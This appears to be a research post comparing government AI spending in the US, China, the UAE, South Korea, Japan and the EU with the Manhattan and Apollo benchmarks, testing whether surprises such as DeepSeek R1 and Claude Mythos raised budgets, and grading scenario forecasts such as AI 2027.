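The UAE's effort is the largest relative to GDP of any country covered so far. MGX's goal of $10 billion a year equals 1.9 percent of the country's GDP, more than twice the Apollo program's peak share of US GDP, though outside investors now supply part of the money. Humain's investment in xAI alone equaled about a quarter of a percent of Saudi GDP. The UAE's national security adviser or the Saudi crown prince chairs the companies that spend the money, and no legislature can hold up the spending as Congress has held up the Genesis Mission's budget.

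MGX's investments look much more like a portfolio than a mobilization. The fund backs three competing companies, while a government that wanted one project to win would concentrate its resources. Semafor reports that the fund sees them as different businesses, with OpenAI strongest among consumers and Anthropic among corporate customers. MGX's minority stakes also give it little control. If the US government took over the leading labs, as officials consider doing in AI 2027, MGX would have a claim to compensation but no say in the decision.

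Gulf money does not seem to determine how fast OpenAI and Anthropic grow. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and MGX's annual target is about 2 percent of that six-month total. The two labs could probably have raised the amount of MGX's target from other investors.

Domestic computing is closer to mobilization because the state chose the sites, leads the construction and negotiated for the chips. Aschenbrenner saw a danger in this, asking in 2024, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" G42 must run its chips under security rules that the Commerce Department approved, and OpenAI is due to be a major tenant, so Dubach goes too far in arguing that what Aschenbrenner warned against has now happened. Xiao describes AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Renting out computing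 is a sensible plan for a country that expects to sell less oil, but much of the capacity then serves foreign customers. Aschenbrenner's concern would become more serious if the full 5 gigawatts opened and held the most advanced models, since a government that controls the land and the power supply could then pressure the companies inside.

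## Whether DeepSeek-R1 and other surprises raised state spending

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some takeoff scenarios assume that other governments will react similarly, spending public money soon after officials notice visible improvements in AI. If so, small programs could grow within months of the next big advance, and today's budgets would be a poor guide to future ones.

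Timing alone can't show that a surprise made a government spend. Governments announce AI programs so often that some will always come soon after a notable model. A convincing case would meet four conditions:

- The government made the decision after the event.
- The money was new, rather than moved from an existing program.
- Officials gave the event as a reason.
- The government had no earlier plan to spend the same sum.

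Officials' statements are useful but imperfect evidence. A government may not want to admit that a rival's product alarmed it, and a minister who already wanted more money can use a shock as an excuse.

### Why R1 was a surprise

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 was about as capable as OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek had apparently built it at a fraction of the cost. Technology and chip shares fell sharply the following week (Lim, 2025, *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek*). JPMorganChase's analysts argue that R1 showed the gap between the United States and China was already much narrower than many had thought, but didn't change the competition between them. Even China's leaders seem not to have expected R1, according to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

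It was unclear whether governments should respond by spending more, because a country may need fewer chips than it had planned to buy if a company can train a leading model cheaply. Gulf Today (2025) reported this doubt in an article about Europe's gigafactories. Ha Jungwoo, who led AI research at the South Korean internet company Naver, drew the opposite conclusion. He correctly noted that the published cost of DeepSeek's earlier V3 model left out trial and error, and argued that South Korea needed many more GPUs so that its researchers could run experiments that might fail. Naver stood to benefit from such a policy.

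The first official reactions to DeepSeek cost almost nothing. South Korea blocked it on government devices on February 6, after Australia and Taiwan had done the same.

### The announcements around R1

| Date in 2025 | Decision | Earlier planning |
|---|---|---|
| January 17 | China approves a 60 billion yuan AI fund | Complete before R1 |
| **January 20** | **DeepSeek releases R1** | |
| January 21 | Four companies announce Stargate | Almost certainly negotiated before R1 |
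| Late January | Bank of China promises 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry over five years | The bank lists the plan with its work for 2024 |
| February 11 | The EU launches InvestAI | AI factories program began in 2024 |
| February 20 | South Korea expands its AI computing plan | A smaller plan was due by the end of March |
| February 28 | Beijing's city government announces a 100 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics | Unclear |
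| March 6 | China announces a national venture capital fund | Cabinet promised measures in September 2024 |
| May 1 | South Korea's parliament passes 1.9 trillion won for AI | A committee had approved a much smaller sum |

Officials approved China's 60 billion yuan AI fund on January 17, 2025, before R1 came out, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reported its creation on the day R1 came out. The fund can look like a response to R1 because *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025) reported in April that two ministries had established it. Verdict noted that the fund followed tighter American export controls on chips, which are a much more likely cause.

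The companies behind Stargate announced the $500 billion venture one day after DeepSeek released R1. They could hardly have agreed on it overnight, and the federal government put no money into it.

Bank of China's AI promise averages 200 billion yuan a year. In its 2024 results, the bank reported that its loans to "strategic emerging industries" grew that year by 26 percent, or about 510 billion yuan, to 2.47 trillion yuan. The promise could therefore fit within the growth the bank had already achieved before R1.

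European officials had several reasons for InvestAI, and none of their main statements named DeepSeek. On February 10, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented gigafactories as the next step after the EU's AI factories, mentioned that leading American companies had announced similar projects, and recalled her earlier idea of a European AI laboratory modeled on CERN, the particle physics center (speech reproduced in IEU Monitoring (2025)). The next day she said that three new generations of models had appeared in just over a year and that some people expected AI to approach human reasoning within another year (von der Leyen (2025), *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). This suggests that AI progress in general influenced the plan.

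InvestAI also fits a policy that predates R1. The Commission had selected the first seven AI factories, worth €1.5 billion, in December 2024 (Agence Europe's *EU launches first “AI Factories” to accelerate innovation and development in Europe*). InvestAI's initial EU funding wasn't new money. *European Commission Announces Action Plan for an “AI Continent”* (Wójtowicz, 2025) attributes the wider AI plan that followed in April mainly to worries about European competitiveness, and gives Donald Trump's presidency as the immediate reason for its timing. InvestAI clearly meets only one of the four conditions, that it came after the event. The European Commission expects construction of the first gigafactory to start in 2027, two years after R1.

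China's venture capital fund has an even longer history. Officials had been calling for "patient capital" (money from investors who can wait years for a return) since 2023, according to China Policy's *launching a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund*. In September 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to help the industry after a sharp decline in the venture capital market (China Daily's *New measures to fill the gap in VC market* (2024)).

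On January 2, 2025, Chinese officials finalized guidelines telling government venture funds to focus on early-stage, small, long-term and "hard technology" investments (General Office of the State Council, 2025). *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025) reports that the national fund had the same four priorities when it opened that December.

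Yicai reported that the official reason for the fund was a chronic shortage of money among technology start-ups. Nover, in *China announces a state-backed AI fund*, put the announcement in the context of R1, but it came only about six weeks after R1's release, and the policy was much older. R1 may have encouraged officials to announce the fund in March, but it didn't hurry the opening, which took another nine months.

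R1's effect on the Beijing city fund is harder to judge. DealStreetAsia's *Beijing sets up $13.7b fund to boost AI, robotics innovations* called it the latest very large regional fund since DeepSeek's breakthrough. Local officials had a strong political incentive to link themselves to a national success, so R1 may well have played a part. But the fund has a 15-year term, according to Zhang (2025) in the Chinese outlet TMTPost, so its 100 billion yuan averages less than 7 billion a year.

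### South Korea bought chips

South Korea is the clearest case of R1 changing a budget. Before R1, the government aimed to secure 30,000 advanced GPUs by 2030. The country had about 2,000 at the end of 2023 (IANS's *South Korea to secure 10,000 GPUs this year*, 2025). On February 4, two weeks after R1, Science Minister Yoo Sangim said the country should have all 30,000 by early 2027. The same day, opposition lawmakers held an emergency meeting on the "DeepSeek shock" (The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought... "GPU Supplementary Budget Gains Momentum"*).

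South Korea's government already planned to publish a computing plan by the end of March. It expanded that plan in response to DeepSeek, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Acting President*. On May 1 the science ministry announced that parliament had approved an extra 1.9067 trillion won ($1.3 billion) for AI, including 1.6341 trillion for 10,000 GPUs (The Asia Business Daily's *AI Supplementary Budget of 1.9 Trillion Won Finalized*). During the regular budget talks, a parliamentary committee had approved only 321.7 billion won for GPUs. The final GPU budget was about five times as large, and the increase of about 1.3 trillion won comes close to meeting all four conditions.

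Besides R1, Choi Sang-mok, South Korea's acting president, cited the enormous investment plans that the United States and the EU had announced. Earlier that week he had described AI as a contest between national innovation systems, in a statement quoted in Reuters' *South Korea aims to secure 10,000 GPUs for national AI computing center* (2025). Choi Minhee, an opposition lawmaker who chaired the science committee, complained that South Korea was considering 1 trillion won for AI research while Trump was proposing 700 trillion. The second figure is roughly the $500 billion planned for Stargate, so she was using a private American investment plan to argue for South Korean public spending.

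The GPU purchase also brought forward spending that the government had planned for later in the decade, but the target remained 30,000 chips. Speed matters in a takeoff, so this counts in favor of the claim, but buying the same chips sooner is a smaller commitment than buying more. The whole extra AI budget was 0.07 percent of South Korea's GDP, less than a fifth of the Manhattan Project's share.

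### ChatGPT changed rules before budgets

ChatGPT was probably a bigger shock to governments than R1. It showed that China was behind despite years of heavy investment, and the Chinese government responded mainly by relaxing its rules. In April 2023 regulators proposed that developers guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. After researchers objected and companies such as Baidu lobbied, the final rules in July were much milder.

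The Carnegie Endowment's researchers don't attribute this change to ChatGPT alone. China's economy grew only 3.1 percent in 2022, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips that October, a month before ChatGPT's release. Both gave officials reasons to help technology companies. The chip controls also explain Big Fund III better than ChatGPT does, since China founded it 18 months after ChatGPT's release and had already created two similar funds.

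Outside China, the best examples of new money are small or only partly public. In April 2023 Britain's government set aside £100 million, about 0.004 percent of GDP, for a taskforce on foundation models, the kind of general-purpose AI behind ChatGPT. MGX is much larger, and its timing is consistent with a response to ChatGPT, but Abu Dhabi had long invested oil wealth in technology and might have bought shares in AI companies anyway. The largest American subsidy, the CHIPS Act, passed before ChatGPT came out.

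### Mythos and the 2026 mathematics results

Another surprise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gave governments a direct security reason to act. Announced in spring 2026, it could find software flaws that the best human experts and earlier AI systems had missed.

In June the White House issued two directives that Lackey ranks among the most ambitious in the history of American AI policy. *The Mythos Race* (Lohrmann, 2026) discusses the first alongside the expansion of Glasswing, Anthropic's program that gives selected organizations access to Mythos. But the administration's emergency budget request that month contained no dedicated money for AI software. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that agencies that wanted to use Mythos were also waiting for instructions on how to get it.

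By July the federal cybersecurity agency was using Mythos to search government code for flaws (The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026)). This practical response to a new capability may be more useful than a large research program, but an agency can often pay for the staff and model access it requires out of its existing budget.

The Pentagon's $46.0 billion request for an AI Arsenal was far larger. But the department prepares its budget over many months, so it probably settled on the plan before Mythos appeared.

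Britain's announcement is the most plausible case of new spending. Its plan of October 24 listed £621 million for AI, including £415 million for four security programs (EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026)). The cyber measures included £70 million for a center that looks for vulnerabilities and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield. Mythos would be a good reason for both, but the minister gave a broader one, that Britain can't risk depending entirely on foreign technology (Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026)). Even if all £621 million were new and spent in one year, it would be about 0.02 percent of GDP.

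Some people in China called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek" because this time an American model had shown that China was further behind than it had seemed. Reports of the 2 trillion yuan plan for a national computing network followed two months later. Chinese officials had already mentioned the same sum in January 2025 as a forecast of total investment, so the figure did not originate as a response to Mythos, though Mythos might have helped turn the forecast into a plan.

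The mathematics results are too recent to show whether they raised state spending. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in October 2026, and on November 20 Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced on October 4, is a task force and doesn't show that Congress will spend more. Senate appropriators made their low offer for the Genesis Mission on November 12, soon after the October results and before the proof. The president's budget request for 2028, normally due in February 2027, will be a better test.

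### A crowded calendar

Governments would probably have announced many AI plans in the first quarter of 2025 even without R1, because politicians like to have something to announce at major events, and several were already scheduled. DeepSeek released the model on the day of Trump's inauguration, three weeks before an international AI summit in Paris and six weeks before the annual session of China's legislature.

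Governments also made large spending commitments in the months before R1. Japan's ¥10 trillion plan, announced in November 2024, was fifty times as large as the extra AI budget that South Korea passed after R1, though Japan's plan was spread over seven years and was mostly for chips.

Japan and South Korea, both close to China, had to write new budgets after R1's release. South Korea's president proposed tripling the AI budget for 2026, while Japan's support for chips and AI fell from the previous year's high level. If surprise were the main influence on spending, the two countries' budgets would probably have moved in the same direction.

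Export controls and chip shortages lasted longer than any single surprise, and they made it clearer to governments what to buy. China needed its own chip suppliers because it couldn't rely on American ones. South Korean researchers needed GPUs that cost around 50 million won ($35,000) each and were hard to find. R1 made South Korea's shortage politically urgent, but without the shortage the government would have had much less reason to spend the money on chips.

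### Could the effect be slow or indirect?

The four conditions may be too strict. Parliaments usually pass one main budget a year, so a surprise in January might not affect spending until the following year. A surprise could also enlarge an existing plan without producing a new one, as in South Korea. And few officials would list every influence on a decision.

The tripling of South Korea's AI budget for 2026 is the best evidence for a delayed effect. The increase was several times larger than the extra budget passed in May 2025. But Lee Jae-myung, who made AI one of his priorities, became president between the two budgets. R1 may have made the increase easier to justify, but there's no good way to separate its influence from his.

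DeepSeek's own fundraising may be another case of R1 raising state spending. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) cited reports that China's Big Fund would lead an investment of up to $7.35 billion in the company. This was 16 months after R1, but part of the delay came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had refused outside money for years, so the state could hardly have bought shares sooner. R1 seems to have made DeepSeek worth investing in, but it may not have increased China's total spending on AI, because the Big Fund had raised its capital in 2024 and could otherwise have invested it in other companies.

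The investment also continued an older trend. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to the research company PitchBook. Reports of DeepSeek's fundraising began in mid-April 2026, so Mythos might explain the timing just as well as R1 does.

Surprises could also raise state spending indirectly, by prompting companies to invest and rival governments to respond. ChatGPT encouraged American companies to invest heavily in data centers. Von der Leyen then cited American projects when she proposed gigafactories, and South Korea's acting president cited American and European plans when he expanded his country's. I find this version of the argument the most convincing because it matches what officials said. It also means that inflated headline sums can raise real spending elsewhere, as Choi Minhee's comparison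 suggests. So far, though, this process has produced much more private than public spending. J.P. Morgan's researchers estimate that American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, almost 400 times South Korea's extra budget.

### How close is this to a wake-up?

In Davidson's model, spending accelerates once AI could readily automate a certain share of cognitive work. R1 is a weak test of this idea because people learned more from it about who could build advanced AI, and how cheaply, than about what AI could do. Governments' modest response to R1 doesn't show that they would ignore AI that could replace millions of workers. Mythos and the mathematics results are closer to the trigger in Davidson's model, but few governments have completed a budget since then.

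Private investors have behaved much more like the "relevant actors" in Davidson's model than states have. Among governments, only South Korea clearly raised spending soon after a surprise and gave that surprise as a reason. Its AI budget then grew faster than anything in the model, though from a small base and for several reasons. Elsewhere, officials mostly responded with bans, looser rules, directives and security work, or with programs they were already preparing.

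South Korea also gives some idea of how fast a willing government can move. Its parliament passed the extra budget 101 days after R1, and the science ministry then spent a month choosing companies to host the GPUs, according to the OECD. That is quick for public spending, but in AI 2027, AI goes from speeding up research to superintelligence within a single year. A government moving at the same pace could not order any chips until more than a quarter of that year had passed.

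## How actual commitments compare with the scenarios

The US government obligates about 0.01 percent of GDP a year to AI, and the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP was 38 times as large. The gap is smaller in some other countries, and in several it closes if announced funding counts as spending.

In dollar terms, the benchmarks have grown with the economy since Berg and Ho calculated them. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses IMF forecasts from October, puts US GDP at $32.64 trillion for 2026. The Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent of GDP would now be $131 billion a year, and the Apollo program's 0.8 percent would be $261 billion.

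### The United States

| US program | Annual amount | Share of GDP | Manhattan benchmark is larger by | Apollo benchmark is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission awards | $0.6 billion | 0.002% | 213 times | 426 times |
| Federal AI contracts | $2.8 billion | 0.009% | 47 times | 94 times |
| Chip support, AI part | $6.0 billion | 0.018% | 22 times | 43 times |
| All three | $9.4 billion | 0.029% | 14 times | 28 times |

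The narrow count is $3.4 billion a year. It includes $613 million of Genesis awards, assuming the Energy Department spends them all in one year, and $7.2 billion of contracts spread over 31 months. The middle count adds chip support, for a total of $9.4 billion a year. That support consists of $20.8 billion of grants, research awards and loan costs over ten years, or $2.1 billion a year, and $35.4 billion of tax credits over nine years, or $3.9 billion a year.

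The broad count is fifteen times the middle one:

- The Pentagon requested $112.5 billion for AI, networks and autonomous systems in fiscal 2027.
- The CHIPS Act's $50 billion appropriation and $75 billion loan program, each spread over ten years, and the full $60 billion tax credit, spread over nine, come to $19.2 billion a year.
- The Genesis Mission's headline sums total $8.5 billion.
- Virginia, Texas and Georgia forgo $5.1 billion a year in data center taxes.

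The total is $145 billion, or 0.45 percent of GDP, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's share. It leaves out the $91.8 billion in contract ceilings because agencies would pay for most orders under those contracts from Pentagon budgets already counted in the total. It also leaves out the government's Intel shares, which the chip grants paid for, and Stargate, which has no federal money.

More than half of the broad count, $85.2 billion, is one-time Pentagon money that Congress hasn't approved. Without it, the total falls to $60 billion, or 0.18 percent.

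### China

Voronoi gives China's GDP as $21.55 trillion, so China's Manhattan and Apollo benchmarks are $86 billion and $172 billion a year. The middle count ranges from $3.8 billion, for the AI part of the three newest national funds, to $21 billion, for all government venture investment in firms loosely related to AI. The Manhattan benchmark is 23 times the lower figure and four times the higher one, while the Apollo benchmark is 45 times the lower and eight times the higher.

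The broad count includes the draft national computing network, which would cost $59 billion a year. It also includes $27.4 billion a year from Bank of China's lending promise, $7.0 billion from the national venture fund's hoped-for 1 trillion yuan spread over twenty years, $4.8 billion from Big Fund III and $0.9 billion from Beijing's city fund. Together they total $99 billion a year, or 0.46 percent of GDP. The count excludes the national AI fund because some of its capital came from Big Fund III.

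An even higher estimate comes from the research firm Capital Economics, which thought China could allocate up to €120 billion of government money to AI within months, about 0.7 percent of GDP, according to *Is Europe being left behind in the AI boom?*. None of the programs announced since comes close to using that much budget money.

### The United Arab Emirates

In the UAE's economy of about $540 billion, the Manhattan benchmark is only $2.2 billion a year and the Apollo benchmark is $4.3 billion. MGX aims to do $10 billion of deals a year, which is 4.6 times the Manhattan benchmark and 2.3 times the Apollo benchmark. Even if outside investors supplied three quarters of that money, MGX's own share would exceed the Manhattan benchmark.

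The broad count adds $10 billion a year for the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE and another $10 billion a year for matching it in the United States, assuming each takes three years. That brings the total to $30 billion a year, or 5.6 percent of GDP. The count excludes the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge to the United States because the government hasn't assigned any part of it to AI.

MGX's $10 billion is only a thirteenth of what the same benchmark would require from the United States.

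### Six economies side by side

| | Narrow count | Middle count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $3.4 billion (0.01%) | $9.4 billion (0.03%) | $145 billion (0.45%) |
| China | No figure | $4–21 billion (0.02–0.10%) | $99 billion (0.46%) |
| UAE | No figure | Up to $10 billion (1.9%) | $30 billion (5.6%) |
| Japan | $2.5 billion (0.06%) | $5.9 billion (0.14%) | $20 billion (0.47%) |
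| South Korea | Up to $7.1 billion (0.38%) | Up to $8.5 billion (0.45%) | $14 billion (0.76%) |
| European Union | Up to $2.9 billion (0.01%) | About the same | $57 billion (0.28%) |

Japan's shares of GDP use the IMF's 2026 GDP forecast of $4.34 trillion, reported in *IMF：日本GDP明年或降至全球第六* (张, 2026). Japan's narrow count includes only its budget for a domestic AI model. The middle count adds 59 percent of its chip budget and the subsidy cost of its loans for the Ohio power plants. The broad count combines a seventh of the ¥10 trillion plan with a third of the Ohio plants' $33 billion cost. Counting Japan's entire $550 billion pledge to the United States would raise the broad count to more than 4 percent of GDP, but most of that pledge has no stated connection to AI.

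South Korea's narrow count is the AI budget its president proposed for 2026, and parliament probably passed slightly less. The middle count adds the estimated public cost of the National Growth Fund's AI and chip investments. It omits the tax credit for chipmakers, so it could be too low. The broad count covers all of the fund's planned AI and chip money, including the private half.

For the EU, the narrow count includes the whole €2.6 billion for AI factories, as if governments spent it all in one year. The broad count adds €40 billion a year from InvestAI to an eighth of the €86 billion expected under the Chips Act. France's €109 billion is left out, like Stargate, because nearly all of it is private or foreign.

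The broad counts for the United States, China and Japan are almost the same share of GDP, but this is a coincidence. The American count depends on an unfunded military request, the Chinese count on a draft plan, and the Japanese count on power plants in Ohio.

Of the six, only South Korea and the UAE reach the Manhattan Project's share under the middle count. Both are small economies, and neither is concentrating the money on one AI project. Even at the top of every range, the six middle counts total about $58 billion a year, less than half of what a Manhattan-scale program would cost the United States alone.

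### What companies spend

Private investment passed both benchmarks some time ago. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates that AI investment in the United States will reach $581 billion in 2026, or 1.8 percent of GDP. That share is more than four times the Manhattan Project's and more than twice Apollo's. The bank expects the share to rise to 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028.

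Goldman Sachs starts with the capital expenditure of the large US cloud companies, which analysts expected to total $794 billion. It subtracts their 2022 spending, on the view that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. It then adds investment by other companies, including Asian ones, and estimates the US share from the locations of announced projects. These adjustments raise the world total to $1 trillion but put the US part about $200 billion below the usual headline figure.

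Some of the assumptions are hard to verify, and the bank warns that it may count some leased equipment twice. The bank ran two cross-checks, one using the profits of companies that supply the build-out and the other using government investment and trade data, and they gave nearly the same totals.

The US middle count equals 1.6 percent of that $581 billion, so if the government stopped all the spending in the middle count, the total would change little, at least in the short run.

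The research firm TS Lombard estimates that the United States will spend 2 percent of its GDP on AI in 2026, more than 80 percent of an $800 billion world total (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). Goldman Sachs puts the American share at 58 percent, partly because it counts more foreign companies and assigns some of the cloud companies' spending to other countries.

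TS Lombard's figures for other countries help to check the state totals. Roeloffs, in *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*, gives data center spending as about 0.4 percent of GDP in China and 0.2 percent in the eurozone. If China's figure covers both public and private spending, the state can't have reached the Manhattan Project's share through data centers unless it paid for all of them, though spending on chip factories would be additional. In Europe, the broad count of 0.28 percent is higher than what TS Lombard expects everyone in the eurozone to spend, which suggests that the announced sums are much larger than actual spending on construction so far.

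Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, about $2.3 billion a day, they spend the equivalent of the annual US middle count in just over four days. Between January and October, they raised their combined spending plans for the year from about $640 billion to at least $720 billion, and that increase is more than eight times the middle count.

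Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which now includes xAI, and puts the five companies' planned spending at up to $828 billion. That is not far below the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defense. But four of the five spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. A government can fund a money-losing project for years if legislators agree, while these companies depend on lenders and shareholders who were already nervous in October.

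### Are states speeding up?

Announcements grew very fast until 2025. The table lists the largest new headline sums announced each year, showing full totals rather than annual amounts. It leaves out the 2022 CHIPS Act, general pledges to invest in the United States, and funds without a fixed size, such as MGX.

| Year | Largest new headline sums | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Britain's AI taskforce | $0.1 billion |
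| 2024 | Japan's chip and AI plan, China's Big Fund III | $113 billion |
| 2025 | InvestAI, Bank of China's promise, China's venture fund, the AI and chip part of South Korea's growth fund, Stargate UAE | $569 billion |
| 2026 | China's draft computing network, the Pentagon's request | $408 billion |

The total grew fivefold in 2025 and then fell by more than a quarter. The fall would be larger if China's network were dated to January 2025, when officials first mentioned the same sum.

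South Korea's AI budget rose sharply in 2026, while Japan's fell. In the United States, the value of federal AI contracts has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, judging by the midpoints of the last two periods that Denford and colleagues studied. At that rate, it would reach $131 billion a year in early 2029. This growth is the best evidence that state spending could catch up with the scenarios, but it started from a very low base, some of it probably comes from relabeling contracts as AI, and Congress would have to approve a huge increase in spending.

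Money also takes a long time to move:

| Program | Time since announcement or enactment | Progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | 8 months | The Energy Department had chosen 278 projects |
| US–UAE chip framework | 12 months | The first advanced chips had arrived |
| Japan's pledge to the United States | 14 months | Lenders had committed 2 percent |
| EU gigafactories | 22 months | Companies were still bidding |
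| CHIPS Act | 44 months | Commerce had paid out a third of the money for plants |

Even the CHIPS Act figure makes the government's record look better than it was, because most of the money paid went to Intel on special terms. By contrast, Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus computing cluster in just over four months, and that even 16 months would have been impressive for a project of that kind.

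The national project scenario assumes three years of spending and a training run that finishes by the end of 2027, so about two thirds of the money should have been spent by now. At the Manhattan Project's level of spending, that would be $244 billion. Since September 2023, the US government has obligated $7.2 billion through AI contracts and selected or awarded $0.6 billion in Genesis projects. It has also paid out $13.1 billion in chip grants, many of which have little to do with AI. Excluding tax credits, these total less than a tenth of the $244 billion.

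A government that started in January 2027 could still buy the chips for the Apollo-scale project in one year, if the chips were available. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, a dollar buys 1.69 times as much computing in the third year as in the first, so buying all the chips in the third year would cost $576 billion instead of $732 billion. The lower figure is almost exactly what Goldman Sachs expects all investors to spend on AI in the United States in 2026. The government would have to outbid companies that have already ordered most of the chips, and it would have no time to build the data centers.

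### Claims that have come due

The scenarios also contain date-specific claims about governments, and a few can now be checked. The claims about China and the Defense Department come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025).

| Claim | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China begins to nationalize AI research | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
| China sends over 80 percent of new AI chips to one zone | Mid-2026 | Many companies and regions still buy their own |
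| Defense Department expands direct contracts with the leading AI company | Late 2026 | Contracts with four companies signed in mid-2025 |
| World spends $600 billion on AI data centers (Dean) | 2026 | About $1 trillion of AI investment, on a wider definition |
| World invests $500 billion in AI (Aschenbrenner) | 2026 | About $1 trillion |
| US president considers nationalizing the leading company and declines | February 2027 | Not due |
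| US government starts an AGI project (Aschenbrenner) | 2027 or 2028 | Not due, and no such project exists |

The forecasts of total investment were too low, and the largest claim about state mobilization has not come true on time. The claims about Chinese chips look especially wrong, because the large investments by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would make little sense if four fifths of new chips were going to a state zone.

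Secrecy could hide part of a Chinese effort. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written in April by a forecaster who had worked on the original timelines, found little activity from China that matched the scenario, but allowed that some might not be known. The forecaster took this as evidence that China would matter less than the scenario assumed. The American parallels it lists are mostly about hacking by AI models and conflict between the government and Anthropic, and the only spending among them is Anthropic's Pentagon contract.

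Events could also be following the scenario's order at a slower pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, although computing capacity was mostly on schedule. The scenario places China's nationalization in mid-2026, about 14 months after its publication. At 65 percent of the pace, it would take almost 22 months and happen in early 2027.

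This is a fair reason to wait before rejecting the claim. But the grading covers only predictions for 2025, and none of those were about state spending. AI Futures Project had not published grades for its 2026 claims by late November. A general adjustment for slower AI progress also can't explain why private investment ran ahead of schedule while state mobilization didn't happen.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written with substantial help from Claude, gives Aschenbrenner similarly mixed grades. It judges that investment has exceeded his forecast and that the government project is still an open question. It also marks him wrong for expecting open models to fall far behind, since some were only three to six months behind the best closed ones. This weakens his case for a national project, which depends partly on keeping algorithms and models secret. A commenter replied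 that the open models were still far enough behind for the race to matter. Either way, a government has less reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a lead that may last only months.

### What would reverse the result?

The US middle count depends on several uncertain estimates. The table changes them one at a time and then combines the most generous ones.

| Change to the US middle count | Annual total | Percentage of the Manhattan benchmark |
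|---|---|---|
| No change | $9.4 billion | 7% |
| Count 79 percent of chip support as AI | $11.5 billion | 9% |
| Count all chip support as AI | $13.7 billion | 10% |
| Use 2028, the tax credit's most expensive year | $14.4 billion | 11% |
| Add a $10 billion classified program | $19.4 billion | 15% |
| Assume the contract search found only a fifth of AI spending | $20.6 billion | 16% |
| Raise the chip tax credit to $160 billion and count it all as AI | $23.3 billion | 18% |
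| Add tax breaks for data centers | $27.7 billion | 21% |
| Combine the generous assumptions | $64.3 billion | 49% |

The data center row doubles the known losses in Virginia, Texas and Georgia to allow for other states. It also assumes that early federal tax deductions cost 1.4 percent of all $581 billion of American AI investment, even though buildings generally don't qualify. The last row uses average annual costs, not the 2028 peak.

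Counting every subsidized chip as an AI chip would still leave the total at a tenth of the benchmark, so the AI share of chip subsidies matters very little. Classified spending matters more, but a secret program would have to cost about $121 billion a year to close the gap by itself, which would be very hard to hide.

The United States falls far short of the Manhattan benchmark under the narrow and middle counts but passes it under the broad one, because of the Pentagon's request. Under stricter rules, the country would still have fallen slightly short if Congress had provided all $112.5 billion and the Pentagon had spent it within a year. The total with Genesis and chip support would have been $119 billion, or 91 percent of the benchmark, and much of that money would have bought drones.

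China would need to change less. If Beijing adopted the national computing network and paid for all of it with public money, the network would add $59 billion a year to the upper end of the middle count, bringing it to $80 billion, or 0.37 percent of GDP. That is nearly the Manhattan Project's share. If state telecom companies paid half the network's cost from customer revenue, the share would be 0.23 percent.

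## State control of AI that needs little spending

Public spending may be the wrong measure of mobilization, because a government could direct companies' money instead of raising its own. As a share of GDP, companies already invest more than four times as much in American AI as the government spent on the Manhattan Project. In the AI 2027 scenario, US officials plan to give the leading lab its rivals' data centers without any appropriation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute.

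### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, comes closest to giving the president the power to control AI with little spending. It lets the government allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and make companies fill certain orders first. A president could try to use it to put one lab first in line for chips or to reserve data center capacity. The act also offers antitrust protection to companies that cooperate under a government-approved agreement, which could help rival labs share computers.

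Priority orders change who gets goods first, but someone still has to pay for them. Renting the 27 million H100-equivalents in Berg and Ho's pooled project for 100 days, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost the government $130 billion, almost exactly as much as a year of spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. The government could make the favored lab pay instead, but the bill would exceed the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026.

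The known uses of the Defense Production Act for AI are much milder. In October 2023 President Biden invoked it in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms, but then turned to procurement law.

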